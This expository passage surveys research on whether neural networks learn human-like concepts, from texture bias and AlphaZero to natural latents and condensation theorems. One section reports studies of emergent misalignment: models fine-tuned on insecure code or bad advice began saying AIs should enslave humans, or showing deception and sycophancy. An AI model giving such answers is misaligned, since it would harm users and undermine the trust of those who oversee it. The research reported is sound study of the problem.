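People would use anatomy, which also works in new places. The network adopts it only with a medium amount of training data, because with more data the location clues become worth the difficulty of using them. Marty and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits with a misleading colour that was easy to use and watermarks that were hard to use. As the training set grew, networks switched between features in the order the formula predicts. More data can therefore move a network towards the human concept and later away from it.

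The formula needs a measure of description length, which again depends on the language. Researchers often measure a network's simplicity by how small its weights are. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that which functions have small weights depends on how the network translates weights into functions. Choosing an architecture therefore raises the same problem for networks that Goodman raised about choosing a language. Anyone who explains good generalisation by small weights must also explain why the network's translation suits the world.

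### Textures and invisible patterns

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people chose one of the two, they chose the shape 96% of the time, compared with 22% for ResNet-50, then a standard image classifier.

Katherine Hermann, Ting Chen and Simon Kornblith found in 2020 that networks learn to sort such pictures by shape at least as easily as by texture. Much of the bias towards texture came from how researchers prepared training images, especially random cropping, which cuts up shapes but leaves textures intact. With gentler cropping and added blur, noise and colour distortion, networks mostly chose the shape. The bias has also become weaker in large models. In 2023 Google's ViT-22B, with 22 billion parameters, chose the shape 87% of the time.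 Texture bias is therefore better evidence about how training data can favour one concept than about which concepts are inherently easy for networks.

A second difference has lasted longer. Tiny changes to an image that people cannot see can make a network misclassify it. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in 2019 that this is partly because networks use real patterns that people don't notice, which they called non-robust features. Their experiment had three steps:

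1. They chose a random new class for each training image, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
2. They changed the image slightly, so that an existing network classified it as the new class. To people it still looked like a dog.
3. They trained a new network on these images with the new labels.

The labels in this training set look random to a person. Yet the new network classified 63% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The invisible patterns must therefore also predict the classes of ordinary photographs.

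Networks with different architectures often learn the same non-robust features, which helps explain why an image altered to fool one network frequently fools others. Separate networks can thus converge on a concept that people do not have. As of 2024, the best networks trained to resist such changes still misclassified about a quarter of altered images on a standard test with ten classes.

Accurate predictions also may not show what a language model has learned. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four models 100 or 200 labelled examples of a rule such as "at least two of these three conditions hold". The examples ruled out every other rule in the class. The models often labelled new cases accurately but described the rule wrongly, typically by adding irrelevant attributes or making a condition too broad. Asking them to reason first did not reliably help, but training them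 to state rules did, even for rules of a different form. The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. A model that described the rule wrongly may also still have used the right one but been unable to report it.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and the new examples usually fit both narrow and broad concepts. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. These answers fit both the narrow concept "write insecure code" and the broader concept "give people harmful help".

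The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% before the fine-tuning. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

The effect did not appear after training on secure code, or when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model generalises from the intent behind the answers as well as their content. The effect also occurred in a model that had previously learned only to predict text, so it does not depend on safety training.

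If networks adopt the easiest concept that fits, the broad concept should be easier to learn than the narrow one. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo and others found this earlier when they compared how efficient and how stable each solution is. Zhang and colleagues then looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using five schedules for changing the size of the training steps. They compared pairs of runs to see whether one could have the same or lower training error but behave better on other questions. The largest difference in behavior they found was small, and it shrank as they collected more answers. In most of their experiments, misalignment also grew as the training error fell. These results are indirect evidence that the narrow solution is hard to reach, since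 other training methods might still find it.

A broad concept could be easy to learn because the model already represents it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a representation in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same text twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Differences in its internal activity therefore reflected how the speaker was described. For each of four subjects, Nadaf summarised these differences with four directions in a 5,120-dimensional space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

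Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing these directions from its activity. The rate of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. However, removing the directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour of giving bad advice.

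All this evidence comes from a single model, which did not show the contrast that led Betley and colleagues to stress intent. It gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% of the time after fine-tuning on the same code presented as educational.

Even broad misbehaviour does not spread evenly. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far 822 chat prompts lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's internal representation. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning. Rewriting advice in the training examples as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, cut the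 rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

Li and colleagues also doubt that all these models learn the same concept of misbehaviour. They calculated the direction in which each kind of training shifted a model's activity. For one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made its behaviour worse.

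They conclude that fine-tuning does not simply switch the model to an evil persona, because instructing a model to be evil produced no such pattern with distance. This conflicts with Nadaf's interpretation, though less so if fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already has and familiar-looking prompts bring out that persona most. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) supports a link of this kind. Fine-tuning under a system prompt affected behaviour more widely when earlier training had brought that prompt's persona closer to the model's default.

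Some reported effects come from superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples appeared to undo the misalignment mostly because the good and bad answers differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, covers 8 open models, 13 fine-tuning datasets and 3,202 test items on eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models that misbehaved at nearly the same overall rate often showed different kinds of misbehaviour. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect, so the bad answers caused the misbehaviour. Domingues and colleagues add that researchers have tested the competing explanations on different models and data, so it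 is still unknown why bad answers have this effect.

These studies make it likely that networks often learn the broad concept more easily, but which concept is easier depends on what the model has already learned. A model trained on a lot of text about reckless and malicious people may need only a small change to imitate them. For a learner without such concepts, "write insecure code" might be easier.

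### Chess concepts that people had missed

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that they could decode many human chess concepts, such as material advantage, from its internal activity. AlphaZero also played far better than any person, so it may have had useful concepts that people lacked.

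Lisa Schut, Nenad Tomašev, Been Kim and colleagues looked for such concepts in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, which they first released in 2023. They compared the network's activity along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with its activity along weaker alternatives, and searched for directions that consistently separated the two. Each direction was a candidate concept, which had to pass two tests:

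- **It had to be teachable.** A version of the network that did not yet know the concept had to choose AlphaZero's moves more often after training on positions that illustrated it.
- **It had to be new.** The concept had to fit the patterns in AlphaZero's own games better than those in human games.

Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts. They studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, then tried new positions with the same concepts. All four did better on the new ones. With only four players, practice or differences between the positions may explain part of the improvement.

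The study is evidence that a network can adopt concepts that people don't already have but can learn. Existing human concepts are therefore only some of the ones that people could learn and use. The study provides little evidence about how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could not learn, because the first test removed everything that was hard to teach.

### Whether separate networks agree

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh, Phillip Isola and colleagues proposed that networks become more alike as they become more capable, even if they learn from different kinds of data. On their account, images and sentences are both produced by the same underlying reality, and good models of either converge on the same statistical model of that reality. They suggested three causes:

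- A network that has to perform many tasks has fewer suitable representations to choose from.
- Larger networks are more likely to find a representation close to the best one.
- A bias towards simple functions leads networks that could use many different representations to the same simple one.

Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to the image's own caption. The score was the fraction of the ten that matched. It was higher for more capable language models, but still low in absolute terms. Chance would give about 0.01, and they left open whether a score of 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten, counts as strong agreement.

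*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that other measures of similarity can rise with model size even when networks have nothing in common. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), for example, compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs in one model with those between the same pairs in the other. When models have many dimensions and the test uses few inputs, CKA gives positive scores to unrelated representations. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

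To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled which caption belonged to which image and recalculated the best match many times. If $s$ is the real score and $c$ is the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$\max\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

Gröger and colleagues calibrated similarity scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models, rescaling them so that chance level becomes 0 and a perfect score stays 1. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a chance level of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Calibration reduced the correlation between centered kernel alignment (CKA) and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between nearest-neighbour overlap and capability stayed near 0.85, but the models did not agree on exact distances, even among neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis,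 that networks converge on which things are near each other.

Two later papers disagree about how far this goes. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that the important difference is between relations and distances, not between local and global structure. They measured relations globally with the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. After calibration, larger models still agreed more on which inputs these trees link.

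You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link if the models disagreed about its length. A 1% difference in length barely reduces the credit under their most tolerant setting, leaves about 37% of it under the middle setting, and leaves almost none under the strictest. Agreement increased less with capability under stricter settings, both for nearest neighbours and for spanning trees.

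In October, Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) pointed out that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. In the models they studied, these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that two models' trees shared. Most of the agreement that You and colleagues describe as global is therefore local. The models also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this excess increases with model size.

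Shi and colleagues also questioned whether calibration had disproved global convergence. The chance level for the best match between layers depends on how many dimensions a model effectively uses, so subtracting that level can remove or even reverse a real trend. For one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between model size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When they instead compared fixed layers, in the middle or at the end of the models, calibrating CKA did not cause this reversal. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

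Measured agreement between models also depends on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that the overlap of nearest neighbours falls sharply on much larger test sets. But ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs and only the closest 0.001% of a million, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stays fairly stable if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the test set. Models may thus agree that two pictures both show dogs without agreeing on which two dogs are most alike.

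This coarse agreement may be enough for two learners to share everyday categories. If people sort objects by the nearest prototype, as Gärdenfors proposed, learners with the same prototypes need to agree only on which one is nearest to each object, not on the distances. But current networks agree on only some of an object's nearest neighbours, and nobody has shown that they agree on the borderline cases between concepts.

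Similarity between networks also doesn't establish what their representations stand for. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose that dogs activate some internal state, and so do horses in poor light. The state could mean "dog", in which case the horses activate it by mistake, or it could mean "dog or badly lit horse", in which case there is no mistake. Even if two networks shared this state exactly, comparing them would not show which meaning is correct. Landau and Keren suggest looking at how the rest of the network uses the state and what counts as success when it does.

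### Whether the agreement comes from human data

The networks in these comparisons learned from photographs and text produced by people, who chose what to photograph, which categories to name and what to mention in a caption. Most of the networks also have similar architectures and learn by gradient descent. They could agree because of these similarities, and a learner with other senses or interests might form different concepts. Calibration does not address this objection, because it only rules out agreement by chance.

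Training networks on enough different kinds of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, would remove the influence of any one source. But the combined data would still reflect human choices, because people designed the instruments that produced it and decided what to measure.

Some human-like concepts can arise without human examples. AlphaZero formed many human chess concepts without seeing a human game. Networks trained on images develop edge detectors much like those in the visual systems of cats and monkeys, which did not learn from photographs. In both cases, however, the task limits which concepts are useful. The rules of chess make material important to any strong player, and detecting edges is an efficient way to encode almost any natural scene. Neither result shows that a learner without human data would form the concept "dog", let alone "harm".

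AlphaZero also formed concepts that people had missed, so a system that learns without human data can agree with people on some concepts and differ on others. A stronger test would compare networks that learned about the everyday world by interacting with it, without labels, captions or photographs chosen by people. Until such a test is done, agreement between existing networks is good evidence about learners that share human data, but much weaker evidence about learners that do not.

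## Natural latents and condensation as theorems on shared concepts

A theorem that all learners of some broad kind must share certain concepts would be stronger evidence than any comparison of existing networks. Such a theorem is hard to prove because a learner can lack any given concept and still predict its observations perfectly.

In the earlier example of barking and tail-wagging, half the animals were dogs, and each habit occurred in 90% of dogs and 10% of other animals. Alice explains the pattern with the hidden variable "dog". Bob has no such concept and believes that barking leads directly to wagging. In his model, half of all animals bark, and tail-wagging occurs in 82% of those that bark and 18% of those that don't. Both models predict that 41% of animals do both, 41% do neither, 9% only bark and 9% only wag, so no amount of data about these two habits could show which model is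 right.

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine made this kind of indeterminacy famous. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit parts" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit", because all three are present on exactly the same occasions. In a 1975 paper, Quine discussed whole theories of the world that agree on every possible observation but differ in what they posit.

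Yet people do manage to translate. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. Wentworth and Lorell then ask which properties of a concept would guarantee that it can be translated.

### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same data. The data come in two parts, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as two regions of space or two periods of time. Alice and Bob agree on this split, and their models have the same predictive distribution over the two parts. Each model also contains a latent variable, and the two latents may be completely different. Two conditions matter:

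- **Mediation.** A latent $\Lambda$ mediates if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once its value is fixed. It then accounts for everything the two parts have in common.
- **Redundancy.** A latent $\Lambda'$ is redundant if each part alone determines it, so that $\Lambda' = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$ for some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$.

A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives almost exactly the same temperature, which makes temperature redundant. It also mediates, because the detailed motions of molecules in two distant chunks are nearly independent given the temperature.

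"Dog" mediates between barking and wagging, but it is not redundant. Entropy measures uncertainty as the average number of bits needed to specify a variable's value. Whether an animal is a dog has an entropy of 1 bit, and learning whether it barks only reduces this to 0.47 bits. If each part of the data contains five such habits instead of one, either part alone leaves only 0.04 bits of uncertainty, and "dog" is close to a natural latent. Whether a concept is a natural latent therefore depends on how much of the world each part covers.

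### Why translation is guaranteed

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For two parts and exact conditions, the proof is short:

1. Fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are now independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too.
2. These two functions always have the same value, which is the value of $\Lambda'$. For any possible value $a$,

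$$P(\Lambda'=a \mid \lambda) = P(f_1(X_1)=a \mid \lambda)\,P(f_2(X_2)=a \mid \lambda) = P(\Lambda'=a \mid \lambda)^2.$$

3. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares. Given $\lambda$, one value of $\Lambda'$ is therefore certain and all others are impossible, so $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$.

The translatability theorem follows from this. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions and both their latents mediate. Then Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

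If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so Bob's mediator determines it. For the converse, suppose Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediator he chooses. Bob can choose $X_1$ itself, since nothing about $X_1$ remains to be explained once he knows it, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_1$. By the same argument, it must be a function of $X_2$, which makes it redundant.

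If both agents have natural latents, each latent determines the other, so the two are the same concept under different names. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, and it is the smallest mediator because every other mediator contains all its information.

In the opening example, Bob's latent is whether the animal barks, which does not determine whether it is a dog. This is consistent with the theorem because "dog" is not a natural latent over two single habits.

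### Approximate translation

Real concepts meet these conditions only approximately. Redundancy then fails by the entropy that remains once one part is known, and mediation fails by the mutual information that remains between the parts. The theorem becomes

$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_1) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2).$$

This holds because the uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ splits into the part that remains after the learner observes $X_1$ and the part that $X_1$ removes. The first part is at most $H(\Lambda' \mid X_1)$. The second is at most the information $X_1$ gives about $X_2$ and $\Lambda'$ together, given $\Lambda$, which is no more than $I(X_1;X_2 \mid \Lambda) + H(\Lambda' \mid X_2)$.

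With five habits in each group, for example, any latent that fully explains the connection between the groups must leave at most about 0.09 bits of uncertainty about whether an animal is a dog. Bob could then predict as well as Alice only if his model contained this information somewhere.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound with a coin whose bias is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes the median (whether heads or tails was more common), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them exactly. The first batch determines its own median, while the second leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median. This uncertainty comes almost entirely from biases within about 0.03 of one half, where the two medians may differ.

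If we assume an error of 0.058 bits for each batch, the theorem guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 0.12 bits. Since the first batch has no error, the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. The actual value is about 0.04 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, because it accounts for only 0.94 of the about 3.9 bits of information that the two batches share. The bias mediates perfectly between the batches, but no finite number of flips determines its exact value. Rounding the bias makes it easier to determine from either batch alone, but leaves more of the dependence between the batches unexplained.

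Wentworth and Lorell earlier used a weaker form of redundancy, which requires only that each part reveal as much about the latent as both parts do together. The bias nearly meets this condition, but the resulting guarantees are weaker and harder to interpret. Wentworth and Lorell believed they had proved that an approximate latent of the weaker kind always implies that one of the stricter kind exists. They withdrew the proof in an update to the online version of *Natural Latents* because it had a fatal flaw, and the problem is still open.

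### How much the agents must already agree on

The theorem makes the substantial assumption that Alice and Bob split the data in the same way. Suppose Bob describes each animal by whether it barks and whether it is "consistent", meaning that it either barks and wags or does neither. This description contains the same information as "barks" and "wags". But 82% of the animals that bark are consistent, and so are 82% of those that don't, so Bob's two variables are independent. With no correlation to explain, he has no reason to posit dogs. Like "grue", "consistent" looks contrived only to someone who starts with other terms.

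Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separate places or times. This would rule out "consistent" if the two agents observed barking in one place and wagging in another. They also require the agents to agree on only one pair of observables. But the agents must then already divide the world into places and times in the same way, which the theorem does not explain.

The agents must also make exactly the same predictions, because *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) showed that nearly identical predictions are not enough. Suppose the data has two parts, each a string of a million bits, and there are two hypotheses. Under "copy", the strings are random but identical, and under "independent", they are unrelated. Alice gives "independent" a probability of $2^{-50}$, and Bob gives "copy" that probability.

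The whole string, with a million bits of information, is very nearly a natural latent for Alice, while a constant with no information is just as close to being one for Bob. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, is only about 50 bits in either direction. Two distributions can therefore be close, relative to the amount of data, while their natural latents have almost nothing in common.

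This may matter little in practice. Fifty bits of evidence correspond to odds of about $10^{15}$ to 1, which would change most people's minds about almost anything. A decisive experiment can rightly change the concepts a scientist uses. Agents that have learned from similar data are also unlikely to differ in this way.

*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) partly addresses the problem that a latent may be natural only under one particular mixture of beliefs. Suppose an analyst averages several models of share prices and finds that "market conditions" is a natural latent under the average. If this stays true however the analyst weights the models, then "market conditions" is approximately natural under each model separately. The latent would fail this test if one of the models produced random prices. The theorem does not show that any latents pass the test.

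### When natural latents exist

Redundancy requires that $f_1(X_1)$ always equal $f_2(X_2)$, which strictly limits which values of $X_1$ and $X_2$ can occur together. An exact natural latent exists only if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given the shared value of some functions $f_1$ and $f_2$ that meet this requirement.

Peter Gács and János Körner studied these constraints in 1973. Their measure of common information is the entropy of the most informative variable that both parts determine. To find this variable, draw a dot for every value of $X_1$ and every value of $X_2$, and join two dots if the values can occur together. The dots form one or more connected groups, and either part is enough to tell which group the data belong to. If $K$ is the group, then

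$$I(X_1;X_2) = H(K) + I(X_1;X_2 \mid K).$$

Here $H(K)$ is the Gács–Körner common information. The last term is zero exactly when $K$ mediates, so an exact natural latent exists if and only if the common information equals the mutual information.

They are rarely equal in noisy data. Every combination of barking and wagging occurs, so all the dots are connected and the common information is zero, although the two habits share 0.32 bits of mutual information. The same is true of two Gaussian variables, unless their correlation is perfect or zero. With a correlation of 0.99, they have 2.8 bits of mutual information but no common information, because any pair of values is possible. A little noise can destroy an exact natural latent even if it hardly changes the correlation.

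For this reason, the interesting cases are approximate. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die with an unknown bias, rolled 1,000 times. If each roll counts as a separate part, the bound is poor because it grows with the number of parts. If the first 500 rolls are one part and the last 500 the other, both parts give nearly the same estimate of the bias.

Another example is a system in which some properties are conserved over a period while the rest become thoroughly mixed. The starting and ending states then share only the conserved properties, which can be determined from either state. Natural latents are therefore most plausible for quantities that leave many traces. A concept that leaves only a few noisy traces may not be a natural latent, even if it is useful.

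### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable that accounts for everything a collection of observations has in common. Most collections have structure at several levels, such as features shared by all animals, by all dogs, or by two dogs from the same litter. In *Condensation: A Theory of Concepts* (2025), Sam Eisenstat studies how to divide a description of data into many latents with different scopes.

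*Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the idea with the example of an information desk. Clerks keep the answers to visitors' questions in notebooks and tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible. The amount of text stored does not matter, but duplicated text gives the clerk more to fetch when a visitor asks two related questions. It is therefore better to explain differential equations once, in a notebook tagged for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics.

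In the mathematical version, the questions are observed variables $X_1, \dots, X_n$. For each set $A$ of observations there is a latent $Y_A$ that contributes to exactly those observations, though most of these latents may be constant. The latents that contribute to an observation must together determine it. The cost of asking about a set $B$ of observations is the conditioned score,

$$\chi_B = \sum_{A \cap B \neq \varnothing} H(Y_A \mid Y_{\supsetneq A}),$$

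where $Y_{\supsetneq A}$ stands for all latents with a broader scope that includes $A$. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a narrow notebook always fetches the broader ones too, so the narrow one need not repeat them. The score can never be lower than $H(X_B)$, the information in the answers themselves. A condensation is perfect if the score equals this minimum for every possible set of questions.

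Take a small clustering problem. Rooms 1 and 2 are in one house, and rooms 3 and 4 are in another. An observation of a room reveals whether the season is cold or warm, whether the house's heating is on, and whether the room's window is open. All of these are independent and equally likely to go either way, so each observation contains 3 bits. The scores depend on how the information is organised:

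| Organisation | Room 1 | Rooms 1 and 2 | Rooms 1 and 3 | All rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate file for each room | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| One file for everything | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Separate files for the season, each house's heating and each window | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Lowest possible score | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The first two arrangements contain all the information, and one file for everything is as compressed as possible. But only the third is efficient for every set of questions, and its latents are the variables a person would use to describe the situation.

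Eisenstat proved that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold:

- **Reconstruction.** Each latent is a function of every single observation it contributes to.
- **Hierarchy.** Once all the latents with a broader scope are fixed, a latent is independent of every other latent that is not narrower than it.

Clusters of measured points nearly meet these conditions. The centre of a cluster contributes to every point in it, but a single point gives only a rough estimate of the centre, so the score stays slightly above the minimum.

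For some data, no condensation is close to perfect. Suppose two observations are independent coin flips and the third is their parity. Any two of the three are independent, so no latent that carries information can be computed from each of two observations alone. Each observation then needs its own file, and fetching all three takes 3 bits, although together they contain only 2 bits of information.

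The result also depends on the retrieval rule. If visitors asked only one question at a time, a separate file for each room would be just as efficient as the organised version, and the learner would have no reason to identify the season as a shared variable. Demski finds the rule somewhat artificial and suggests balancing efficient storage against efficient retrieval. This would reward shared concepts even when visitors ask single questions, but no such theory exists yet.

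### What the objectivity theorem guarantees

Suppose two learners each find a perfect condensation of the same observations. Eisenstat proved that, for each scope $A$, the latents of scope $A$ or broader in either condensation together determine those in the other.

The proof combines observations to isolate a concept. In the example, suppose one learner's collection for rooms 1 and 2 consists of the season and the first house's heating. Either room alone reveals this collection, so the other learner's latents for room 1 must determine it, and so must its latents for room 2. These two sets have only the latents for both rooms in common, and they are independent given those common latents. By the argument that a mediator determines a redundant variable, the common latents alone must determine the season and the heating.

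Eisenstat's objectivity theorem (Theorem 6.8 in the paper) covers imperfect condensations. It bounds the remaining uncertainty about one learner's collection, given a chosen set of the other learner's latents. The bound sums two kinds of error. The first is the uncertainty that remains when a learner reconstructs the collection from observations unaffected by the latents outside the chosen set. The second is the dependence that remains between groups of latents once the latents they share are fixed. A slightly larger set usually gives a better bound, because it includes information that has leaked into neighbouring concepts. The errors accumulate with each step of the proof, so the guarantee is weaker when isolating a concept takes many steps.

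Even in the perfect case, the theorem does not guarantee that individual latents match. Suppose the second learner replaces "the heating is on" with "the heating suits the season", which is true if the heating is on in the cold season or off in the warm one. Anyone who knows the season can convert one into the other, so the scores are the same and both condensations are perfect. But someone who doesn't know the season learns nothing about whether the heating is on from the fact that it suits the season. "Green" and "grue" are related in the same way, since anyone who knows the time of examination can work out each from the other. The theorem therefore guarantees that whole systems of concepts can be translated into each other, but it does not solve Goodman's problem for single words.

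This result may suit Eisenstat's aims. According to Demski, Eisenstat regards Wentworth's theory as too objective and wants to explain what different agents have in common without assuming the world has one correct representation. Demski adds that the mathematics is more objective than this aim suggests, because when its conditions hold, there is a correct set of latents, up to such translations.

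### How the two theories fit together

Results from 2026 show that natural latents are a special case of condensation. Given a natural latent over some observations, a learner can use it as the latent that contributes to all of them and put the remaining information about each observation in its own file. This gives a condensation whose error is at most the sum of the natural latent's mediation and redundancy errors. The theorem that two natural latents determine each other then follows from the corresponding theorem about condensations.

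In the other direction, one condensation contains many natural latents. The season is a natural latent over rooms 1 and 3. Over rooms 1 and 2, the natural latent is the season together with the first house's heating. Over all four rooms, the season alone does not mediate, because rooms in the same house also share heating. The season and both heating systems together do mediate, but no single room reveals all three.

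This last combination is a weak natural latent, meaning that a learner can recover it from the observations even if any one of them is missing. In any good condensation, the latents that contribute to at least two observations in a set together form a weak natural latent for that set. The condensation also provides an ordinary natural latent when nearly all the information shared by two or more of the observations is shared by all of them. Condensation is therefore better than natural latents at describing subjects with several levels, such as taxonomies.

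### Concepts that need many observations

Perfect condensation requires each observation alone to determine every latent that contributes to it, which is rarely realistic. In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a weaker standard, almost perfect condensation, which requires that there are not too many latents, that any large enough set of the observations a latent contributes to nearly determines that latent, and that the latents approximately fit the hierarchy.

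Eisenstat illustrates this with dice of different biases drawn from a bag. Each observation is the sum of two dice, and the latents are the biases. If someone rolls each of the 45 possible pairs of ten dice 100 times, each die contributes to 900 of the 4,500 sums. A single sum gives little information about either die, but several hundred sums involving a die are enough to estimate its bias well. Any two dice have only 100 sums in common, so their latents are easy to tell apart.

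When latents are this well separated, the latents of two almost perfect condensations should match one to one, and each should nearly determine its counterpart once the broader latents are known. Without the separation, a small set of one learner's latents should still determine each of the other's. Eisenstat has outlined these results but has not yet published full proofs.

Almost perfect condensation is also less closely tied to how much information must be retrieved. *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* (2026) proves that a score near the minimum implies the reconstruction and hierarchy conditions, but the converse requires a stronger form of reconstruction. The weaker form is not enough in the dice example, because the clerk must fetch the biases of both dice to answer a question about one sum, and the biases may contain far more information than the answer. Learners can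 therefore agree on concepts that are inefficient for answering small questions, and a preference for retrieving little information would not necessarily lead them to those concepts.

The separation requirement is hard to meet when there is structure at every scale. In a picture of a tree with a large branch, a learner may need to see some of the branch to estimate the tree's overall shape, so the number of observations required for reconstruction must be large. But to separate the concept of the tree from that of the branch, the learner must be able to estimate the tree without seeing the branch, so the number must be small. Both conditions can hold if the branch is tiny compared with the tree, but many things have parts of every size in between.

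In a simpler case, a random walker takes 1,000 steps, each one unit left or right with equal probability, and two learners summarise the route by the walker's position at a few times. One learner stores the position after 500 steps, and the other stores the positions after 400 and 700. Both summaries are reasonable, but no latent of one learner matches a single latent of the other. Given the second learner's two positions, the position after 500 steps is uncertain by about 8 units, compared with 22 units for someone who knows only the starting point. If the second learner also stores the positions after 480 and 520 steps, the uncertainty falls to about 3 units.

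Although the learners have divided the route differently, they can thus translate roughly, using a few of one learner's latents for each of the other's. Eisenstat suggests that this weaker correspondence may be the best one can expect for such systems, and how far it extends is an open question. Many everyday concepts may be like this. For example, two people can agree on how a landscape looks and still disagree on where the hill ends and the valley begins.

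### From translatable concepts to the concepts learners use

*Natural Abstractions*, a 2023 review of Wentworth's research, separates two claims. The universality hypothesis is that many cognitive systems learn similar abstractions. The redundant information hypothesis is that these abstractions are well described mathematically as functions of redundant or conserved information. The translatability theorem only partly supports the universality hypothesis. It guarantees that Bob's latent contains Alice's concept, but Bob may never use that concept separately. For example, he could store all of $X_1$ as his latent and never compute the temperature.

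Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons to expect learners to go further. A system that predicts one part of the world from another through a narrow channel has an incentive to pass on only the smallest mediator. A system that has to work when some inputs are missing has an incentive to track the information all its inputs share. When a natural latent exists, both incentives favour it. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an intuition, not a theorem, and describe the natural latent conditions as a first step.

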